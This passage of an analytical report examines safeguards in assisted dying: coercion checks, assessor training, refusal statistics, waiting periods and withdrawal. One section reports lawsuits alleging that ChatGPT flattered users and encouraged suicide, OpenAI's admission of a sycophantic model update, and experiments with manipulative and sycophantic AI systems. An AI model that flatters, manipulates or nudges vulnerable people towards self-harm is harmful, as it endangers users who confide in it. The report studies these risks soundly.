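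Vagueness also affects families. Allerston (2026), in *Assisted dying*, notes that the bill made pressuring someone into an assisted death a crime punishable by up to life imprisonment, and warns that relatives and professionals might become afraid to discuss the subject. That would make coercion harder to detect, because a sister who is afraid to talk about the request may not tell the assessor what she has noticed.

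*Beyond coercion* (2024), based on research in Vermont, questions whether coercion is the right focus. It describes a man who had lived with cancer for more than 20 years. His wife nursed him until the work became too physically demanding, and he decided to take the prescribed drug soon after she resigned herself to hiring nurses. Because his death would relieve her of caring for him, a conventional check would treat her as a possible threat. But he had been interested in assisted dying for years, and according to the paper it is very unlikely that anyone pressured him. The paper argues that close relationships can support a decision to die as well as undermine it.

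The paper proposes six factors for judging whether influence is undue: the person's competence, whether the decision is authentic, the relationship, the range of options, money, and whether the condition is irremediable. This seems better than asking whether relatives influenced the decision, since they nearly always do. But two of the factors, the options and the condition, concern the applicant's circumstances rather than anyone else's conduct. An assessor who found that the applicant had poor options could be describing structural pressure, even if the family had done nothing wrong.

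### How an assessor looks for pressure

The most important step is to see the applicant alone. An assessor can tell every family that this is routine, so that a son has no reason to think his mother asked for it. If the interview is by video, the assessor also needs to check that nobody is listening from the next room. Even a private interview doesn't make her safe, because her son may question her as soon as it ends.

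It helps to ask a patient about her motives in ways that are hard to prepare for. If she is being coerced, she has probably practised an answer to "Is anyone putting pressure on you?", but she is less likely to have one for "What would your son do if you changed your mind?" The assessor can ask who first suggested assisted dying, who would be upset if she went on living, and who looks after her at night. He should also be able to tell her who would look after her tomorrow, because it may be rational for her to lie if admitting the threat would mean losing the only care she has.

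Further interviews let the assessor compare a person's accounts. Someone repeating a relative's reasons may struggle to explain them a week later, or may sound different when that relative is away. Consistency is weak evidence that the person is choosing freely, though, because an ongoing threat may also keep the accounts consistent.

When an applicant doesn't speak the assessor's language, a relative who interprets for her controls both the questions and the answers. Victoria's law requires an accredited interpreter who is neither a relative nor a beneficiary. It also requires two witnesses to the written request, neither of whom may expect to benefit from the death. Independent witnesses make forgery difficult and give the applicant another chance to speak up. But a witness who meets her only at the signing can't know what her family said to her beforehand.

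Assessors can also check who would benefit from the death by asking about wills, insurance, the family home and the cost of care. Most people's relatives inherit something, so a financial benefit alone is weak evidence of coercion. A will changed last month in favour of the person who drove the applicant to the appointment is stronger evidence.

People who are not assessing the request may hold some of the best evidence of coercion. Alex Ruck Keene, a barrister whom Allerston interviewed, noted that the panel proposed for England and Wales would have had no power to obtain a local authority's safeguarding reports, which record concerns about abuse. Rachel Clarke, a palliative care doctor, told MPs in evidence republished on the website Parallel Parliament that staff and relatives should have a way to raise concerns about a case. A relative who objects to assisted dying could use this to delay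 a freely made request, so someone would have to investigate each concern quickly.

### The Australian training

Every Australian state requires doctors to complete government-approved training before they assess any applicant. White, a law professor who helped design the training in several states, reports in *The Australian experience of safeguarding in assisted dying* that doctors must score at least 90 per cent on its assessment. The training teaches them to see applicants alone and explore their motives. Two doctors must assess each applicant independently, and some states require a third opinion if there is doubt about voluntariness.

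White writes that nobody ineligible has so far received approval in Australia, and that oversight bodies examine every case. Reviewers can find a missing signature or an applicant who doesn't live in the state, but they could easily miss a coerced applicant who had convinced both doctors that the request was voluntary. The test with the 90 per cent pass mark is similarly limited, because it measures what doctors know about coercion, not how often they recognise it.

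A British trial shows how to test whether training improves recognition. Feder and colleagues (2011), in *Identification and Referral to Improve Safety*, randomly assigned general practices in London and Bristol to receive training on domestic violence or to continue as usual. Over the following year, the 24 trained practices recorded 641 disclosures of abuse and referred 223 patients to a specialist service. The 24 untrained practices recorded 236 disclosures and referred 12 patients. The programme also included prompts in the medical records and a named specialist who would take referrals, so lectures alone might achieve less. A similar trial could compare doctors who have taken an assisted-dying course with doctors who haven't.

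### What the published figures show

Few governments publish how many requests assessors refuse because of pressure. Health Canada's *Sixth Annual Report on Medical Assistance in Dying in Canada* (2025) lists 45 requests in 2024 that practitioners judged involuntary, a category that includes external pressure. That is about one in 500 of the 22,535 requests. Assessors may have missed or left out other involuntary requests, because they can stop at the first criterion an applicant fails. For example, a doctor who has already found that a woman lacks capacity has no need to ask whether her son is pressuring her. Some of the 45 may also have been voluntary requests that the doctor misjudged.

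New Zealand law requires practitioners to stop an application if they suspect pressure. The New Zealand Ministry of Health's *Assisted Dying Service* (2026) reports that practitioners identified no such case among the 1,289 applications active in the year to March 2026. At the Canadian rate, they would be expected to find two or three cases a year, but would still find none in about 8 per cent of years by chance. The zero therefore doesn't show that New Zealanders are under less pressure or that their doctors are less observant.

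Prosecutions also seem extremely rare. The New Zealand police received no complaints about the service that year. Sam Ahmedzai, a retired professor of palliative medicine who supports assisted dying, told MPs that he had looked at other jurisdictions and never seen a case go to the police. This is somewhat reassuring, since relatives who disagree about a death often complain. But once a coerced person has died, a prosecution depends on someone else reporting the crime.

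*Elder abuse prevalence in community settings* (Yon and colleagues, 2017) combined 52 studies from 28 countries and estimated that 15.7 per cent of people aged 60 and over had experienced abuse in the past year. Psychological abuse was the most common kind, at 11.6 per cent, followed by financial abuse at 6.8 per cent. In New Zealand, 935 of last year's new applications came from people aged 65 or over. If they experienced abuse at that rate, about 147 of those applications came from someone abused within the year.

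Abuse can drive people towards death. The Domestic Homicide Project, a police research programme in England and Wales, counted 98 suspected suicides by victims of domestic abuse in the year to March 2024, compared with 80 killings by intimate partners. Some people in similar situations probably apply for assisted dying. But an abused person can still make a free decision, and most abusers presumably don't want their victim to die.

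Doctors often fail to recognise abuse. *Diagnosis of Elder Abuse in U.S. Emergency Departments* (Evans et al., 2017) found that doctors recorded it in about 0.013 per cent of older people's visits. Some may have noticed abuse without recording it, and many abused patients come in for unrelated reasons, but the recorded rate is still far below estimates of how common abuse is. *Under the Radar* (2011), a survey of older people in New York State, estimated that for every case known to the authorities, about 24 were not. Clarke told MPs that many doctors have no training in spotting coercion. Sarah Cox, president of the Association for Palliative Medicine, said that doctors can identify obvious coercion but not always the subtle kind.

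An assessment for assisted dying is much more thorough than a visit to an emergency department, and part of the assessor's job is to judge whether the request is voluntary. Assessors therefore probably detect more than emergency doctors do, but there is no good measurement of how much more.

### Is coercion rare, or do assessors miss it?

Supporters read the low numbers as evidence that coercion is rare, and opponents read them as evidence that nobody is finding it. The numbers fit either view because they depend on two unknowns:

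detected cases = requests × share that are coerced × share of coerced requests that assessors detect

The table shows three ways in which Canadian assessors could have arrived at about 45 refusals, supposing for simplicity that all 45 were correct.

| Share of requests coerced | Coerced requests | Share detected | Detected | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22% | 50 | 90% | 45 | 5 |
| 2% | 450 | 10% | 45 | 405 |
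| 20% | 4,500 | 1% | 45 | 4,455 |

The last row is hard to believe. If relatives had coerced a fifth of all applicants, far more nurses, neighbours and estranged siblings would presumably have come forward. Choosing between the other two rows is much harder, although one implies 80 times as many missed cases as the other. Not every missed case would end in an assisted death, since some applicants fail another test or die first.

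To find out whether assessors are missing coercion, researchers would need a second way of detecting it that doesn't depend on the assessors' judgment. Another year of the same statistics wouldn't settle the question. Specialists in domestic abuse could interview a random sample of applicants again, without knowing what the assessors had concluded. With an applicant's consent, they could also speak to her family doctor and social worker.

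Suppose that among 1,000 applicants the assessors suspect coercion in 10 cases and the specialists in 20, and that 5 people appear on both lists. The assessors have then found 5 of the specialists' 20 cases, which suggests that they detect about a quarter of all cases. The estimated total is:

10 × 20 ÷ 5 = 40 coerced requests

This method, which ecologists use to count animals, assumes that both groups' suspicions are correct and that a case missed by one group is no harder for the other to find. The second assumption is doubtful here, because a frightened woman who has rehearsed her answers may deceive both groups. The true total could therefore be higher than 40, or lower if some of the suspicions were mistaken.

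Researchers could also send trained actors to assessors who had agreed to take part in the study. Some would play coerced applicants and others free applicants with anxious families. Because the researchers would know which was which, they could measure how often assessors missed coercion and how often they saw it where there was none. Actors may be easier or harder to read than people who are really afraid, so neither study would be enough alone.

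### Pressure not to die

Relatives also press people to stay alive. Ahmedzai told MPs he had heard from other jurisdictions that families more often say "don't do it". Braun and colleagues give the example of a doctor who threatens to stop treating a patient if she keeps asking for assisted suicide. Victoria's Voluntary Assisted Dying Review Board (2025) still hears of practitioners who ignore or obstruct requests.

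In Canada in 2024, 55 people withdrew a request where those important to them, such as relatives, caregivers or religious leaders, did not support assisted dying. That was about 8 per cent of the withdrawals for which Health Canada has reasons, and slightly more than the 45 requests that assessors refused as involuntary. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a lack of support isn't always coercion. A husband who says he can't bear to lose his wife may give her a good reason to stay, but he is coercing her if he threatens to keep her from her grandchildren.

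Procedures mostly check for pressure to die rather than pressure to stay alive. If a woman says she wants to die, two doctors must ask whether she means it. If she then says she has changed her mind, the process stops, as it should, because nobody should have to justify staying alive. An assessor could still ask her privately whether withdrawing was her own decision, and tell her that she may apply again. Pressure to withdraw is also easier to study than pressure to die, since many people who withdraw live long enough for researchers to interview them.

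### Chatbots and the lawsuits against OpenAI

An applicant may also have spent months talking about her death with a chatbot, in conversations nobody else has heard. The chatbot could mislead her about her illness, agree with whatever she says in despair, or offer arguments that she finds convincing. It has little to threaten her with, because it usually has no control over her care. Braun and colleagues think people can exert pressure unintentionally. If so, one can ask whether a chatbot has pressured her without first deciding whether it has intentions.

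Courts are beginning to consider such influence, though in cases of suicide rather than assisted dying. According to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, were before one judge in San Francisco on 1 December 2026. In one, a father alleges that ChatGPT introduced dark philosophical ideas to his 15-year-old son unprompted, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when the boy asked whether he should kill himself.

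Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. They also cite its models' sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter users, as evidence that the company manipulated people and encouraged dependence.

These are allegations, and OpenAI has admitted much less. In August 2025 it wrote that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Earlier that year it withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model and acknowledged that the update had unintentionally validated users' doubts and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI did not concede in either statement that ChatGPT caused a death, and it has denied responsibility in court for the death of a 16-year-old whose parents sued in 2025.

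Court findings would be stronger evidence than either, but the December coverage reports none against OpenAI. The parties were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product, which would be subject to strict liability rules, or a service, as OpenAI argues. Google and the companion chatbot company Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle several families' claims, so those disputes ended without establishing what had caused the deaths.

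A plaintiff who survived can testify about what influenced him. A man with bipolar disorder filed one of the October suits, alleging that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. His memory can be wrong too, but lawyers can compare it with the transcript.

### How many users, and how do models respond?

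In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That was about 1.2 million people a week, based on the roughly 800 million weekly users the company then reported.

This figure counts people who bring such thoughts to ChatGPT, whether or not ChatGPT caused them. Even if chatbots had no effect, about 72,000 suicides a year would be expected among 800 million people, based on the worldwide rate of about 9 per 100,000. Lawsuits can show what a chatbot wrote to a particular person, but researchers would need to compare similar people who use chatbots differently to learn whether chatbots raise or lower the overall number of suicides.

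Tests of how models respond have given mixed results. In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, McBain and colleagues (2025) put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, 100 times each. Thirteen clinicians had rated how risky it would be to answer each question. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the questions with very low risk and never directly answered those with very high risk. But none of the three models reliably distinguished the intermediate risk levels.

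OpenAI tested its own models on harder conversations about suicide and self-harm, using an automated grader that applied rules the company had written. It reported that an updated GPT-5 met its standards 91 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for the earlier GPT-5. Newer versions have since replaced all of these models, so the scores describe only what users encountered in 2025.

The tests also rest on the assumption that the right response is to prevent a suicide. This is sensible for most users, but a dying woman in Oregon may be asking about a lawful procedure. If a chatbot always treats her question as an emergency, she may conclude that her wish is a symptom and stop asking. A chatbot that readily discusses the law could help her, but it could also make choosing death seem more normal to a depressed teenager who claims to be terminally ill.

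### How persuasive are AI systems?

The largest experiments concern politics. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people whom no model had tried to persuade. The most persuasive version moved people by about 16 points on average, and by 26 points if they had initially disagreed. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained. The models persuaded mostly by supplying many factual claims, and the most persuasive versions tended to be less accurate.

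Persuasion moves firmly held views less. Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* that a model arguing for Kamala Harris before the 2024 American election moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar conversations in Canada and Poland moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

These numbers don't transfer directly to a decision to die. Changing an answer about housing policy has no consequences for a participant, and nobody has to act on it. Most people are also much more attached to life than to their views on policy, which suggests that the effect would be smaller. But most participants had one short conversation with unfamiliar software, while a sick and lonely person may talk to the same chatbot every night for months, and its replies may draw on what she said before.

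Small effects could still matter to undecided people. Suppose people ask to die once their wish to die reaches 70 on a 100-point scale. If a chatbot adds 5 points, someone at 20 still won't apply, but someone at 67 will. An average over the whole population would not show this, and applicants are likely to come from the undecided group.

Experiments on personal decisions are smaller but more relevant to a decision to die. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour and colleagues gave 233 people hypothetical financial and emotional problems to discuss with an AI system. In the emotional problems, about 42 per cent of those who talked to a covertly manipulative system moved towards a harmful option, compared with 13 per cent of those who talked to a neutral one. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and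 colleagues had people discuss a real conflict from their lives. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. If the same happens with a decision to die, a chatbot could move a wavering person towards death by agreeing with them, without ever arguing for it.

No ethics committee would allow an experiment that tried to talk patients into dying. Researchers could instead study reversible decisions, such as whether to try hospice care for a week, and follow participants for months rather than minutes. That would show whether influence accumulates over repeated conversations, which the political experiments did not establish.

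### Why the usual checks work less well

A private interview protects the woman from her son because he has to leave the room, but it doesn't undo months of private conversation with a chatbot. She may have adopted the chatbot's reasons as her own, and she may not consider it an influence worth mentioning. A persuasive friend could affect her in the same way, but an assessor can meet the friend.

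Checking who benefits is also less useful, because the chatbot inherits nothing and a company that earns money from her subscription benefits from her staying alive. Interviewing her several times over a fortnight may not help either, because she can take her phone to every interview and talk to the chatbot in between. She could also use it to practise answering the assessor's questions, including the one about what her son would do if she changed her mind.

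Talking to an AI system can also help expose coercion. A woman who never leaves the house without her son might tell a chatbot what she has told nobody else, and it could explain how to reach someone who can protect her. But if her son reads her messages, the conversation could put her in danger.

Assessors can start by asking, "Have you talked this over with an AI system, and what did it tell you?" The question takes a minute and intrudes little on privacy. If the applicant says that a chatbot told her nothing could relieve her breathlessness, the doctor can correct that claim. The Law Society's proposed code of practice would have been a natural place for such a question.

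### Should assessors read the logs?

Conversations with a chatbot usually leave a record, unlike conversations within a family. Logs could show who first mentioned dying, whether the model gave false information, and whether the applicant's wish changed over time. They could also support the applicant's request by showing that she held the same view long before her son took over her care.

But people tell chatbots about their marriages, debts and fantasies, and about friends who haven't agreed to let a doctor read about them. Someone who expects an assessor to read everything may stop confiding in the chatbot, including about the threat from her son. Compulsory disclosure would also block some uncoerced requests, because anyone who objects would have to choose between her privacy and her exit. It would be easy to evade by deleting the history or using another account. An assessor couldn't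 safely treat an empty log as suspicious, since many people delete their conversations for ordinary reasons.

A patient who talks to a chatbot for half an hour a day also builds up 45 hours of conversation in three months, more than an assessor could reasonably read if the patient has only weeks to live. Software could pick out the passages about death, but someone would have to check that it hadn't missed the important ones. Asking the chatbot's provider for a summary would be unwise, because the provider might face a lawsuit over what the summary revealed.

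Voluntary and limited disclosure seems more reasonable. An applicant could show an assessor only the conversations about dying, or let an independent reader look at them and report specific concerns, such as false medical claims or repeated encouragement to die. Refusing should not count against her. Voluntary disclosure would miss people who hide their conversations, and a controlling son could choose which ones his mother shows.

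Researchers could learn more from chatbot logs that applicants donate for study, with names removed and no effect on their requests. They could compare these with logs from people who have similar illnesses and never apply. Reading every applicant's private conversations would be hard to justify if chatbots had encouraged death for one applicant in 1,000, but assessors would have a much stronger reason to ask for them if the rate were one in ten.

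## Waiting periods and changes of mind

An assessor can learn from interviews and records why someone wants to die, but he has to wait to find out whether she will still want to next week. Most laws therefore set a minimum time between some of the steps and let the applicant withdraw at any point.

A delay gives a crisis time to pass. Someone with lung disease who asks to die during a week of severe breathlessness may feel differently once doctors bring it under control. A delay also lets an assessor hear the applicant's reasons twice and notice if they have changed, and it gives a nurse or relative time to see that something is wrong at home. But a second request adds little if nobody has visited the applicant since the first.

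Waiting periods protect people much less against constant pressure. A woman whose son threatens to stop caring for her will spend the fortnight in his care and still need washing at the end of it, so she will repeat her request.

### How long the law makes people wait

Minimum waits range from nothing to about three months.

| Place | Minimum wait | Exceptions and changes |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon | 15 days between first and last spoken requests | Since 2019, doctors can waive it for patients likely to die sooner |
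| California | 48 hours between spoken requests | 15 days before a 2021 reform |
| Canada, Track 1 | None | 10 days until 2021 |
| Canada, Track 2 | 90 days from the start of the first assessment | Shorter if the person is about to lose capacity |
| Austria | 12 weeks from the first medical consultation | 2 weeks in the terminal phase of an illness |
| Victoria, Australia | 9 days between first and final requests | 5 days from 19 April 2027 |
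| France | 2 days after approval | Law expected to take practical effect in 2027 |

Oregon's waiting period runs while doctors are still assessing the patient, but France's begins only after a doctor has approved the request. The text on the Assemblée nationale website gives the doctor up to 15 days to decide, so a French applicant whose doctor takes all 15 would wait at least 17 days, longer than the minimum in Oregon.

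Canada and Austria both require people who are not close to death to wait longer. CPSO Dialogue's *Coroner Provides Learnings for MAID Track 2 Cases* (2024), from Ontario's medical regulator, describes how Parliament eased some safeguards for Track 1 in 2021 and introduced stricter ones for Track 2.

Several American states have recently shortened their waits. In 2023, Hawaii cut its wait from 20 days to 5 and Washington from 15 to 7, according to Death with Dignity (2025), which campaigns for assisted dying. Maine now lets doctors reduce its 17-day wait to as few as 7. Supporters of that change argued it would spare patients needless suffering, and New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reports that nine people had died during the wait since Maine's law passed in 2019. An American witness whose state had gone from 15 days to 7 told British MPs that 15 days may not seem much to healthy people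 but is extremely long for someone who is dying and suffering (Parallel Parliament, *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill (Third sitting) Debate*, 2025).

Victoria's reform follows the same reasoning. The Victorian Department of Health's *Upcoming changes to voluntary assisted dying* lists the shorter wait alongside wider eligibility. *Ending things on your own terms will soon be a little easier* (Hurley, 2026) describes how Victoria began cautiously and is now removing barriers.

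Some British MPs instead wanted longer waiting periods. Two amendments to the bill for England and Wales would have doubled its reflection periods of 7 and 14 days. My Death, My Decision (2025), a campaign for assisted dying, objected that too many people would then die while waiting for approval.

Legislators can count the people who die during a waiting period, but not those who died after a short wait and would have changed their minds during a longer one. The evidence they see therefore favours shorter periods, whether or not shorter periods are better overall.

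### How much the will to live fluctuates

In *Will to live in the terminally ill*, the best-known study of changing wishes near death, Chochinov, Tataryn and colleagues (1999) asked 168 cancer patients in palliative care to rate their will to live twice a day by marking a 100-millimetre line. A patient's ratings typically changed by less than 10 mm, whether they were 12 hours or 30 days apart. But patients' largest changes averaged 33 mm over 12 hours, 49 mm over a week and 68 mm over 30 days.

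Most patients were therefore fairly stable most of the time, but many had at least one period when they felt very differently. Some of the large swings may be noise, since people don't mark a line exactly the same way each time. A patient's will to live can also fall a long way without her asking for help to die. The study left out 71 per cent of the patients admitted, who either declined or were too ill or confused to take part.

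The pattern supports asking people to repeat a request, even after only a few days. If one day in ten is bad and bad days come at random, two requests a week apart would both fall on bad days only one time in a hundred. Real bad days probably come in runs, because an infection or a panic can last all week, so the protection would be weaker.

In *Total suffering and will to live in persons with life-limiting diseases* (2025), Julião, Antunes and colleagues looked for longer trends among 107 palliative care patients in Portugal and Spain. The patients were asked to rate their will to live daily for 30 days, and they missed about three ratings in ten. Will to live stayed roughly level, usually high, in 78 patients, declined in 23 and grew in only 3.

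These patients hadn't asked to die, and people who ask at an unusually low point are more likely than others to improve. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that a month's wait alone will restore a dying person's will to live. The trend lines also don't show swings that reversed within the month, which are the changes a short wait could reveal.

Treatment may do more than a waiting period to change a person's wish to die. Chochinov and colleagues found that depression, anxiety, breathlessness and general well-being best predicted the will to live, and doctors can often improve at least one of these. A 2002 report on PsychiatryOnline describes a further analysis in which patients whose will to live stayed low had more anxiety and less social support. But the Iberian patients without family support reported a stronger will to live than the others, so the link with support is uncertain.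 French doctors must ensure that an applicant who wants palliative care can get it, but, as Lombard notes, they can't impose it.

### What suicide research adds

Suicidal crises are often short. For *The Duration of the Suicidal Process* (2009), Deisenhammer and colleagues interviewed 82 patients after a suicide attempt. Nearly half said they had made the attempt within ten minutes of first thinking of suicide in that episode, though some of them may have been unhappy for years before it.

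Most people who survive a suicide attempt do not later die by suicide. *Fatal and Non-fatal Repetition of Self-harm* (2002), by Owens, Horrocks and House, reviewed 90 studies of people who had harmed themselves. About 2 per cent had died by suicide a year later, and about 7 per cent after more than nine years. Some of these people had never intended to die, but Seiden's *Where Are They Now?* (1978) followed 515 people who were stopped during an attempt. About 94 per cent were still alive or had died of natural causes, typically more than 25 years later.

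These findings are a strong argument against granting any request within the hour. They are less relevant to people who apply for assisted dying, because even a fast procedure involves forms and two assessments, which take longer than a ten-minute crisis. Many survivors also recovered from whatever had driven them to the attempt, whereas someone with advanced cancer will usually get worse.

The research applies better to people who aren't dying, particularly after a sudden loss or a new disability. Their lives have time to improve, as happened for the people with spinal cord injuries who had been suicidal in the first two years. That comparison suggests a 90-day wait may be far too short for some newly disabled applicants.

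### People who run out of time

Many applicants die of their illness before they can receive an assisted death. CKPG Today (2025) reports that this happened to 4,017 people who had asked for one in Canada in 2024, about 18 per cent of the requests Health Canada counted for the year.

Waiting periods can't explain most of these deaths, because the great majority of Canadian cases come under Track 1, which has no waiting period. Some people applied in their last days, and others had approval but put off using it or hoped never to need it. Still, the figure shows how little time many applicants have. A compulsory two-week wait would presumably have prevented many of the assisted deaths, including those of people who had wanted one for months.

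Without a compulsory wait, a few people die very soon after their request. In Ontario in 2023, 219 people died on the day of their request or the day after, all under Track 1, according to the news site Western Standard. The Catholic Herald's *Same-day assisted suicide in Canada, report reveals* (2026) reports 65 deaths on the same day and 154 on the next. These 219 deaths were about 5 per cent of the province's assisted deaths.

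The chief coroner's review committee examined several of these cases, including that of a woman in her 80s with complications after heart surgery. She told an assessor that she preferred palliative care because of her personal and religious values. The next day her exhausted spouse took her to an emergency department, which discharged her. After a request for hospice care failed, the spouse asked for an urgent new assessment. The first assessor had doubts about the sudden change and wanted to see her again, but a second assessor found her eligible, and the woman died that evening.

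Coelho (2025), a family doctor on the committee who is critical of Canada's system, thinks the assessors neglected the spouse's burnout and should have called in the palliative care team. Zeale, an outlet opposed to assisted dying, reports that most members considered the time and evaluation insufficient. The committee doesn't give an exact count. Catholic Conscience's *MDRC 2024-4* explains that the committee does not seek consensus and describes its members' views with words such as "some" and "most".

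A 15-day wait would have prevented her death that evening. A rule that nobody may proceed while an earlier assessor has unanswered doubts would also have prevented it, and would delay other patients much less, but neither measure would have got her a hospice bed.

The committee selects complicated cases, so nobody can infer from them how many of the 219 deaths were rushed. Someone may talk about assisted dying with her family for a year and make the formal request only when her condition collapses. Coelho also notes that the quick deaths were most common in western Ontario, and worries that some practitioners there approve people too readily. The region may also have more practitioners who can come at short notice. Interviews with families and a check of earlier medical notes could help distinguish between these explanations.

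### Stopping at the last moment

However long the wait, an applicant may change her mind after it ends. French law lets her withdraw at any time, and a doctor must tell her so at the start. On the day of the procedure, a doctor or nurse must check that she still wants to go ahead and that nobody around her is pressing her to proceed or to give up. If someone is pressing her to proceed, the doctor or nurse must suspend the procedure. If the responsible doctor then ends it because of pressure, he must report this to the public prosecutor. If more than three months have passed since the approval, a doctor must also reassess whether her decision is free and informed.

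She can also postpone. Someone who withdraws under the French law has to start again with a new request, so a woman who feels unsure that morning might go through with her death rather than risk losing an approval that took weeks to get. If she can choose another date and keep the approval, she loses almost nothing by hesitating. Jersey's draft law gives a related right to pause the process and ask for a palliative care assessment, which a parliamentary panel welcomed in the States Assembly's *Review of Assisted Dying Legislation* (2026).

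Few people formally withdraw. About 690 of Canada's requests for 2024, or 3 per cent, remain after subtracting those that ended in assisted death, death from another cause or refusal. This could mean that passing wishes to die are rare among applicants, or that the process often moves too fast to reveal them. Some people who had changed their minds may also have died of their illness without telling anyone.

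Who performs the final act affects how easily a patient can stop. A patient in Oregon can leave the prescription unused without disappointing a doctor who has come to her home to end her life. But a professional need not be present when she uses it, so there may be nobody to ask whether she still wants to die or to send a threatening relative out of the room. The Jersey panel wanted patients to perform the act themselves unless they physically could not, partly because it feared that they would have less opportunity to withdraw if a practitioner led the process.

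A final confirmation is meant to protect patients who change their minds, but it also creates a deadline, because they can give it only while they have capacity. Audrey Parker, a Canadian with cancer, had not changed her mind about an assisted death. She said in 2018 that she was dying earlier than she wanted because she feared losing capacity before her preferred date.

Canada responded in 2021 by letting people waive the final confirmation. A consultation draft from the New Zealand Parliament (2025) describes how someone who has met the criteria and chosen a date can agree that the procedure may go ahead even if she loses capacity first. Words, sounds or gestures of refusal still cancel the agreement.

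That protection works only if somebody gives the patient a chance to refuse. Coelho describes a man with Alzheimer's disease who had signed a waiver. The practitioner saw that he no longer recognised them and went ahead without talking to him. In another Ontario case, the treating team had confirmed that a man with cancer had lost capacity. A practitioner withheld his sedation to rouse him, then accepted a mouthed "yes", nods and blinks as evidence that he could decide.

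In one case, the waiver made it easy to skip the last conversation, while in the other, the lack of a waiver gave the practitioner a reason to wake a delirious man and interpret his movements as consent. The Jersey panel warned that practitioners could misread refusals under a waiver, and recommended asking them whether they would be willing to act on a waiver at all. A practitioner could be required to speak to the patient and stop at any sign of refusal, though this might frighten some patients, as defenders of the Dutch doctor argued.

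### How long should the wait be?

An example with invented numbers shows what a longer wait gains and costs. Of 100 people who ask to die, 20 have a passing wish and 80 have a settled one. Half of the remaining passing wishes disappear every 5 days, and people withdraw when this happens. Each day, 2 per cent of the remaining settled group die of their illness or lose capacity. For simplicity, illness takes nobody from the first group. After *t* days:

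passing wishes left = 20 × 0.5^(t/5)

settled people who have lost their chance = 80 × (1 − 0.98^t)

| Wait | Passing wishes left | Settled people who have lost their chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 |
| 2 days | 15.2 | 3.2 |
| 5 days | 10 | 7.7 |
| 15 days | 2.5 | 20.9 |
| 30 days | 0.3 | 36.4 |

In the first day of waiting, about 2.6 passing wishes fade and 1.6 settled people lose their chance. Each further day removes fewer passing wishes because fewer remain. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best wait is 5 days. If a death from a passing wish is ten times as bad as a settled person losing her chance, the best wait is 24 days. A legislature that sets a waiting period therefore takes a position on how bad each error is compared with the other, even if nobody states it.

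Coerced requests would form a third group, which waiting alone does not reduce. If 5 of the settled requests came from relatives' threats, a longer wait would prevent some of those coerced deaths only because the victims would die of their illness first, which is hardly a success for the safeguard.

Suppose that nobody is dying, and that the settled group's daily risk of death or lost capacity is 0.01 per cent instead of 2 per cent. With both errors weighted equally, the best wait rises from 5 days to 42. By then only 0.06 passing wishes remain, and 0.3 settled people have lost their chance. Extending the wait to Canada's 90 days would add almost no protection. But if the number of passing wishes halved every 30 days instead of every 5, 2.5 would remain after 90 days, and a longer wait could make sense.

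A healthy person with 40 years ahead of her loses about 0.6 per cent of her remaining life to a 90-day wait, whereas someone with 90 days left loses all of it. The healthy person would also lose far more from a mistaken death. Both points favour a longer wait for her. For an upload, lawmakers would have to specify whether the wait is measured in calendar days or in days as the upload experiences them.

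This reasoning addresses the risk of losing the chance to die, but it leaves out the suffering during the wait. A person in severe pain with decades to live suffers through each of the 90 days as much as a dying patient would. She at least needs to know when the wait will end and to get whatever relief doctors can offer until then.

### The Dutch "completed life" proposal

Some old people with no serious illness want to die because they feel their lives are complete. In 2020 Pia Dijkstra, a Dutch MP for the liberal party D66, introduced a bill to extend assisted dying to such people from the age of 75, if their wish to die was voluntary, well considered and lasting.

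Under her bill, the applicant would talk to a trained end-of-life counsellor at least twice, over at least two months. They would discuss the reasons for the wish to die and whether other help might change it. A second, independent counsellor would then give an opinion, and a committee would review the case after the death. Since the bill sets no medical criteria, the safeguards depend almost entirely on these conversations and the time between them.

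Two months would be plenty for the passing wishes in the example, but wishes to die among healthy old people may change much more slowly. A government-commissioned study led by Els van Wijngaarden, also published in 2020, estimated that 0.18 per cent of Dutch people aged 55 or over, about 10,000 people, wanted to end their lives although they were not seriously ill. Many of them also wanted to live, and their wish to die varied in strength. Loneliness and worries about money often made the wish to die stronger.

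A 78-year-old widower might ask in November to die, still want to in January, and feel quite different by the summer. A one-year wait, with a conversation every couple of months, would catch more such changes than two conversations in one winter. The wait would take up perhaps a tenth of his remaining life, which is a serious burden if his wish is settled. If he becomes ill during the year, the ordinary Dutch procedure should be open to him without a new waiting period.

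Opponents doubt that any wait would be enough. An official committee chaired by Paul Schnabel advised against a new law in 2016, partly because many old people who consider their lives complete also have several age-related ailments and may already qualify under the existing act. The Royal Dutch Medical Association feared that a separate scheme would make old people feel unsafe or unwanted. The age limit strengthens that fear, since it implies that a healthy person who wishes to die should be helped at 75 but stopped at 74. Removing the limit would remove that implication but open the procedure to people in their twenties, who have far more to lose and whose wishes may take years to settle.

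## Independent review and the arithmetic of combined checks

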